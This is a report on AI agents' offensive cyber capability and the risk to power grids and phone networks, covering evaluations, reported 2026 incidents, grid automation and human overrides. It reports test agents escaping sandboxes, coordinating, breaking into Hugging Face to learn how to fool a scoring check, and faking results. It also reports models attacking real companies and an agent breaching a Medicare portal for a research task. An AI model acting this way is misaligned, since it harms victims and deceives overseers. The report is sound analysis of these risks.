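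Another Booz Allen test suggests that such scores may be too low. The company ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that pairing Sonnet 5 with an inexpensive program was enough to upset the ranking. Any test of an agent measures the tools around the model as well as the model, and attackers can improve the tools without waiting for a new model.

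### Plans that assume the hard part

Frenos, which sells security services, mostly tested how AI models plan attacks. Its October 2026 study ran 16,980 tests on ten models against simulated water and electricity systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Most of the tests (13,884) were individual decisions, while 2,520 were attempts to write a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs.

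The three best models, all commercial, produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36.2 per cent, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 per cent.

"Workable" is generous, because Frenos says the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Getting into the control system is one of the main difficulties of an attack. The models also worked from information that Frenos gave them, and the company says its study doesn't show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't check the scores.

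The open-weight models probably planned less well than the commercial ones because they were less capable. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, presents the difference as a sign of gaps in the models' safeguards, but this is unlikely, because weaker safeguards would make the open models more willing to help. In AISI's tests, the best recent open models performed about as well as commercial ones released four to seven months earlier, so the gap in planning may not last long either.

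### Skill at one site

These tests bear most directly on skill, one of the six conditions for a disaster. Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen tests have considerably weakened the argument, reasonable before 2026, that unfamiliar protocols and equipment would defeat an AI agent that had only learned to attack office computers. AISI sells no security products, so commercial interest can't explain the improvement it measured.

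There is less evidence on whether AI agents can break into industrial systems. Most of AISI's tests gave the agent a foothold, and Zero Energy gave it more access than planned. Booz Allen's model did get through an outer perimeter, but only in a laboratory. In a real attack that Dragos reported in May, someone used AI, mostly Claude, to break into Mexican government organisations and identified a possible route into a water utility's controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

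The tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI agents would have their own reason to act, because people gave them their goals. They also didn't test whether an agent could keep a system down, because nobody was trying to repair the damage while the agent worked. A model that shuts down a controller for one minute has met its objective, even if a technician could restart the controller in two minutes.

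### Would a hundred copies be enough?

Human attackers have found coordination the hardest condition to meet, and van der Merwe considers it the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack. Software has an advantage here because anyone who can run one copy of an agent can pay to run a hundred.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred successful runs against networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. But a human expert could attack a hundred networks like The Last Ones in about 2,000 hours, or roughly one working year, and any state with a hacking unit can already supply that much labour. If this labour had been the only obstacle, we would expect the record to show larger attacks on grids. Cheap AI copies would make a bigger difference to a small criminal group.

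A better argument for the copies is their speed. If a hundred of them could break in within a day, a warning from the first company to discover an intrusion might arrive too late.

The copies wouldn't all finish together, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy was about ten hours faster than its median run, even on the same network. In a coordinated attack, the first copy to finish would have to stay hidden for at least that long while half the others were still working. The wait would probably be longer in a real attack, because companies differ far more than repeated runs on one range. Hiding is also the skill that barely improved between OpenAI's two models.

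An attacker could also accept many failures. If 30 per cent of copies succeeded, as on Cooling Tower, attacking a hundred sites would give control of about 30, provided the failures didn't expose the attack. But that rate may not hold across different sites, because AISI measured it in ten attempts on the same one. Copies of one model might all succeed against a familiar controller and all fail against an unusual one.

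Forescout, another security company, used AI to develop an attack on an industrial controller. It concluded that "substantial barriers remain", but that better models could make it much cheaper to adapt an attack to related devices. This would help attackers most where companies buy similar equipment.

To cause a cascade, the copies would also need to know the current state of the whole grid and revise their plan as operators responded. They could share information faster than people can, but defenders could detect their messages, and the blackout itself might cut them off from each other.

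Many copies of an AI agent could plausibly do the work a large attack requires, and perhaps do it fast enough. It is much less clear that they could predict how a particular grid would react. None of the tests described here measured that, because each took place on a single network.

### What a test of coordination would need

Much of the equipment for a better test already exists. PowerRange, a platform from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, combines office networks and operational technology with a simulated power grid, according to pv magazine's *New simulation platform lets energy operators train against realistic cyberattacks* (2026). A tester can therefore see whether a command causes a blackout. The institute designed the platform to train grid operators and has tried it in two pilot sessions.

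NATO's Locked Shields exercise is closer to the necessary scale. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a power generation system with nearly 70 physical industrial devices, which the SANS Institute prepared for the 2026 exercise. Sixteen teams were due to defend it against live human attackers, and their decisions would affect a national-scale grid. The exercise also tests whether defenders can keep the power on after an attack has succeeded. But most participants are military staff who don't normally work with industrial controls, according to the SANS Institute, so grid engineers might do better.

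A test of AI coordination could connect a few dozen simulated companies to one grid with realistic reserves, protective relays and load shedding. Some companies would share equipment, and others would use controllers that were probably unfamiliar to the models. Each company would have its own staff, who could warn the other companies, disconnect their own computers and switch to manual operation.

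Testers could then compare four attackers given the same amount of time: one agent attacking the companies one at a time, many copies that can't communicate, the same number of copies that can, and a team of people. If the copies did equally well with and without communication, they would have added only extra labour. Much larger blackouts from the communicating copies would be good evidence of coordination.

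The main score should be customer-hours without power, which takes account of repairs, rather than the number of computers the agents controlled. Testers should also record how long defenders take to contain an attack after detecting it, a measure that Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose in *SoK* for AI in critical infrastructure. They point out that research is often done offline under controlled conditions, while operators have to keep old equipment running and have little time for testing. They also warn that organisations using the same AI model can fail together, so some of the simulated companies should share an AI system for defence.

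If every agent in such a test were ordered to attack, testers would still learn only about hijacking. To study unauthorised action, they would have to give some agents ordinary work, such as restoring a failed substation, and enough access to cause a blackout. They could then see whether any agent exceeded its permissions to finish the job.

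## What AI agents in use have done, and how much control they hold

In 2026, several AI companies admitted that agents had exceeded their permissions during internal tests and broken into real organisations. The tests were not designed to check for this behaviour, and the agents often ran without the safeguards used in the public versions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by setting tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym exercise, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of text as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet, but some left the test environment. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.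 These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's makers estimate that, by accident, the specified flaw doesn't work in 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. They held it back because they expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained it, and they broke into another company largely to learn how to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

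METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted the reasons in their written reasoning. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or log-in details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
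| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough because METR had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do the sorting and didn't have time to check it carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of the model and could remove confidential material from the report.

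None of the reasons is a wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, but kept using the stolen log-in details. At least one refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

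### Ten weeks of warnings

Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence:

- Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test. They decided that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 4 July, agents used an internal server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI found that they had also gained administrator control of it. It replaced the server and resumed testing on 7 July.
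- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.
- On 19 July, another alarm went off at OpenAI. The next day staff linked its agents to the attack and stopped the tests.

OpenAI recognised its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after the break-in began. Before that, it had missed or failed to act on several signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

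The attack had partly ended by itself. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know, and the others had found little that helped them. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI could stop the remaining activity because the agents ran on its own computers, and on 25 July it halted all use of the main model involved. Nobody would have that kind of control over the self-copying military agents that Dubber and Lazar describe.

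One cleanup wasn't enough to stop the agents, which bears on whether agents could keep a disruption going despite repairs. Replacing the server erased the first message board, but agents built another within two days. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control.

The attack is also the best evidence so far that agents can coordinate without orders from a person. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group. METR thinks the agents reached results that no single agent could have. But they also overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step before going ahead. They never found the general trick they were looking for. The agents all shared one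 server and worked on the same problem, which is much easier than attacking a hundred electricity companies with different equipment.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but the company also believed its test environment was secure.

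### Other organisations that agents entered

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three victims. In each case the model was given a capture-the-flag exercise and told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

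The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
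- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure. That description is fair for most of them, because the models were doing an assigned job in the wrong place. The runs in which Opus 4.7 knew it was inside a real company are harder to excuse. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents don't establish a trend.

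Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, or around 43 break-ins per million runs. The rate for ordinary work should be far lower, since these models were told to hack something.

An Australian case is more worrying in this respect, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The company said its models had tried to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*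 (2026).

The government didn't notice the intrusion. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August but sent no warning until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The warning went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced in October that AI models under test had entered live systems at Indian organisations and read business records. None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions, which the AI companies reported, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* adds that Google's Gemini reportedly hacked three companies during a test.

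None of the victims named in these accounts runs a power grid or a phone network. But most of the victims are unnamed, so an agent could have entered an electricity company's computers without the public hearing about it. CERT-In didn't reveal which organisations the models had entered, and The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* lists their industries among the unanswered questions.

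### Why an agent might harm a grid

The agents' tasks gave them a reason to break in. Hugging Face and Medicare had information that looked useful, and the agents treated the rules against taking it as obstacles. An agent can therefore attack infrastructure without being hostile, if the infrastructure has something it can use.

An agent asked to explain a power cut might break into a grid operator's computers to read its fault reports. That would be a serious intrusion, but the power would stay on, because cutting it would not help the agent explain the earlier outage and might disconnect the computers it was trying to read.

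An accident is easier to imagine. OpenAI's agents had no need for the server to shut down on 4 July, and they lost a useful tool when it failed. Industrial equipment can be more delicate than a server. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a 2005 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes two cases in which someone sent a routine signal to every device on a network to see which would respond. In one, a nine-foot robotic arm swung 180 degrees. In the other, a chip factory's control system froze, ruining $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

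An agent that scanned thousands of addresses, as Anthropic's did, could disrupt a control network if it found a way in. Newer equipment should tolerate such scanning better, but much of the equipment in service is old. The disruption might shut down one plant or substation, a loss that a grid can normally withstand.

An agent with a job inside the grid is different, because its task could include switching equipment on and off. But so far, attackers have had more obvious reasons to use AI against infrastructure.

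### People using AI against infrastructure

In November 2026, Switzerland reported its first five cyberattacks carried out with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Knudsen's *Melder om det første cyberangrepet mot kritisk infrastruktur utført med KI-agenter* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised IT systems. The Russian news site SecurityLab says there was no serious disruption but that the authorities expect more attacks.

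The label "critical infrastructure" covers banks and hospitals as well as energy and telecommunications. Even a break-in at an energy company may not affect energy supply. In July, someone stole the card and bank details of around 900,000 current and former customers of Origin Energy, Australia's largest electricity and gas provider.

The Mexican intrusion that Dragos analysed came closer to physical equipment. The attacker used Claude to identify the interfaces through which the water utility monitors its equipment, according to Yeni Şafak. Identifying them used to require some knowledge of industrial systems. The attacker failed to breach the controls.

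In August 2026, US agencies warned about AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers. Such scripts could help people attack a controller without knowing its programming language. The month before, attackers had reached controllers at dozens of American waterworks. But writing commands for a controller is easier than knowing what they will do to a particular pump or generator.

Criminals are also using ready-made AI tools to break into networks. According to a November 2026 article by ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, the FBI said that month that they had been using one such tool since at least August, and energy was among the industries they targeted. The article also says Google found that software had turned a newly released security update into a working attack within hours, without human help. Power companies may need weeks to test an update before they install it, which could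 leave them exposed to such an attack in the meantime.

India's CERT-In found that criminals using AI tools needed only a few hours, rather than days, to get from first entry to final damage. Victims who didn't clean up fully suffered another, deeper attack within days. This fits Bahrami and colleagues' concern about attackers who strike faster than victims can recover. However, these criminals wanted money and had no reason to keep a service down.

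### What AI controls in a power grid

Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast and advise. Britain's system operator has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output over the next few hours from satellite images. California's system operator announced a trial in 2025 of Genie, a generative AI program that analyses reports of equipment outages. A bad forecast could leave a grid short of reserves, but a person still decides how much reserve to hold.

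Grids have also relied for decades on automatic controls that act without waiting for a person. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines, and a system called automatic generation control sends power plants new output targets every few seconds. The utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, has about 1,200 automated switches that can isolate a damaged line and reroute power around it. These systems can malfunction, but they follow rules that engineers can inspect and test in advance, and they don't search for unexpected ways to meet a target.

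Software that makes its own operating choices has direct control mainly over batteries and customers' devices. Tesla's Autobidder decides when large batteries, including the 150 MW Hornsdale battery in South Australia, buy and sell electricity. Software run by Octopus Energy, a British supplier, chooses when some customers' cars charge. A large enough fleet of either could matter to a national grid, even though no single device does.

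In 2018, Google let an AI system adjust the cooling in its data centres directly instead of only recommending changes, but limited its control. The system checked each instruction against safety limits, a local controller checked it again, and operators could take back control at any time. A grid company could similarly let AI adjust a battery's output within a range that the AI can't change.

In December 2025, CISA in the US, Australia's cybersecurity agency, and partners in several other countries published voluntary guidance for operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise against relying on large language models for safety decisions, and say people should remain responsible and equipment should have a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to manage without it.

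AI agents are likely to get more access to physical equipment. Working with research laboratories and manufacturers, Anthropic has started a trial of a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. The specification could make it safer to connect agents to equipment, but it should also make such connections more common.

### Solar panels with a distant owner

Home solar panels need an inverter to convert their output into alternating current, and manufacturers can often update or switch off these inverters over the internet. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, found that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over 3 GW of capacity, which exceeds continental Europe's reserves against a sudden loss of generation.

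The panels rarely all produce their full output. If they were running at half output, a manufacturer would have to switch off 6 GW of capacity to remove 3 GW from the grid. Even so, a single company's server could affect the grid as much as several large power plants, whether or not it uses AI.

In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they weren't approved for use there. The American company Sol-Ark, which sells Deye's inverters under its own brand, blamed the manufacturer. Deye said an automatic authorisation check had shut them down, not a person's command. Too few inverters stopped to disrupt the grid, but their owners had lost control of their equipment. Lithuania has since restricted Chinese access to the controls of larger solar, wind and battery installations.

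Other remotely managed equipment can do damage without affecting the grid. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers recently manipulated the refrigeration at French supermarkets to spoil food and start fires.

### What AI controls in a phone network

Phone companies have given software more freedom than grid operators have. For more than a decade, self-organising networks have adjusted the power and tilt of antennas and changed the point at which a moving phone switches from one mast to the next. Other programs turn off some of a mast's capacity at night to save electricity. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an AI agent that looks for problems in the operator's radio network and can start to correct them.

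A mistake at one mast usually does little harm and is easy to undo, so masts are a sensible place to try automation. The core network is riskier. An AI agent with permission to change core routers could make the same mistake Rogers' staff made, and could repeat it on every router before a person noticed.

Google had a roughly similar outage that did not involve an AI agent. On 2 June 2019, a maintenance program that should have stopped network-control software at one location stopped it at several. Parts of Google's network in the United States lost much of their capacity for more than four hours, and the engineers' repair tools had to use the same congested network.

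### How a permitted system could fail

A controller can do harm while working as designed if its information is wrong. In January 2019, a measurement of the power flowing between Germany and Austria froze, and an automatic controller kept using the old value. One evening around nine, this error combined with the usual disturbance when power plants change their output on the hour. Frequency across continental Europe fell to 49.8 Hz, and France disconnected large industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance. There was no blackout. An AI controller given a frozen reading could make the same error, and its response might be harder to predict if its training had included few such readings.

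Many devices can also create a danger by doing something reasonable at the same moment. Suppose a company's software responds to a low electricity price by charging 430,000 cars at once. Each car is doing what its owner wants, but together they add about 3 GW of demand. British rules therefore require new home chargers, by default, to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting. Spread over ten minutes, the same demand grows by about 5 MW a second, which power plants can follow much more easily. The delay protects against a badly timed command, but not against an attacker who can switch it off.

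A poorly chosen target, like the one in Kalra and Boudreaux's energy scenario, is harder to guard against because the system can disconnect too many customers without exceeding its permissions. The operator can cap how many customers the system may disconnect and keep that cap in a separate controller.

### What people can still override

Substation equipment commonly has a switch with "local" and "remote" settings. When a technician turns it to "local", the control centre can no longer operate the breaker. Control-room staff can also take a power plant off automatic control and phone its operators with instructions.

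These overrides are too slow to prevent the first failure. In the earlier example of a grid that suddenly gained 3 GW of demand, load shedding would begin after about 1.3 seconds, so relays and reserves have to handle the surge. Manual control can stop the system from doing the same thing again, but it needs crews. If a company had 200 substations and 20 crews, and each visit took an hour including the drive, switching every substation to local control would take ten hours.

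Home solar inverters are even harder to shut off. An owner can turn one off by hand, but nobody could send technicians to 600,000 houses in an afternoon. The manufacturer can block its own server, or the grid company can disconnect whole streets. South Australia requires new rooftop solar installations to have a company that can disconnect them remotely on official instructions. This helps when there is too much solar power, but it also adds another remote control that someone could misuse.

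Phone companies can pause automatic changes and restore an earlier configuration, provided their engineers have a connection that doesn't depend on the failed network.

People also need to know that something is wrong before they can override an agent. METR found that about 7 per cent of the OpenAI agents' records contained results that an agent had faked. These were small tests, and the faked results were mostly aimed at the scoring program, not people. But an operator who relied on an agent's own record would see the same false result. A grid company that gives an agent control of a breaker should therefore check the breaker's position with a meter the agent can't access, or phone someone at the substation.
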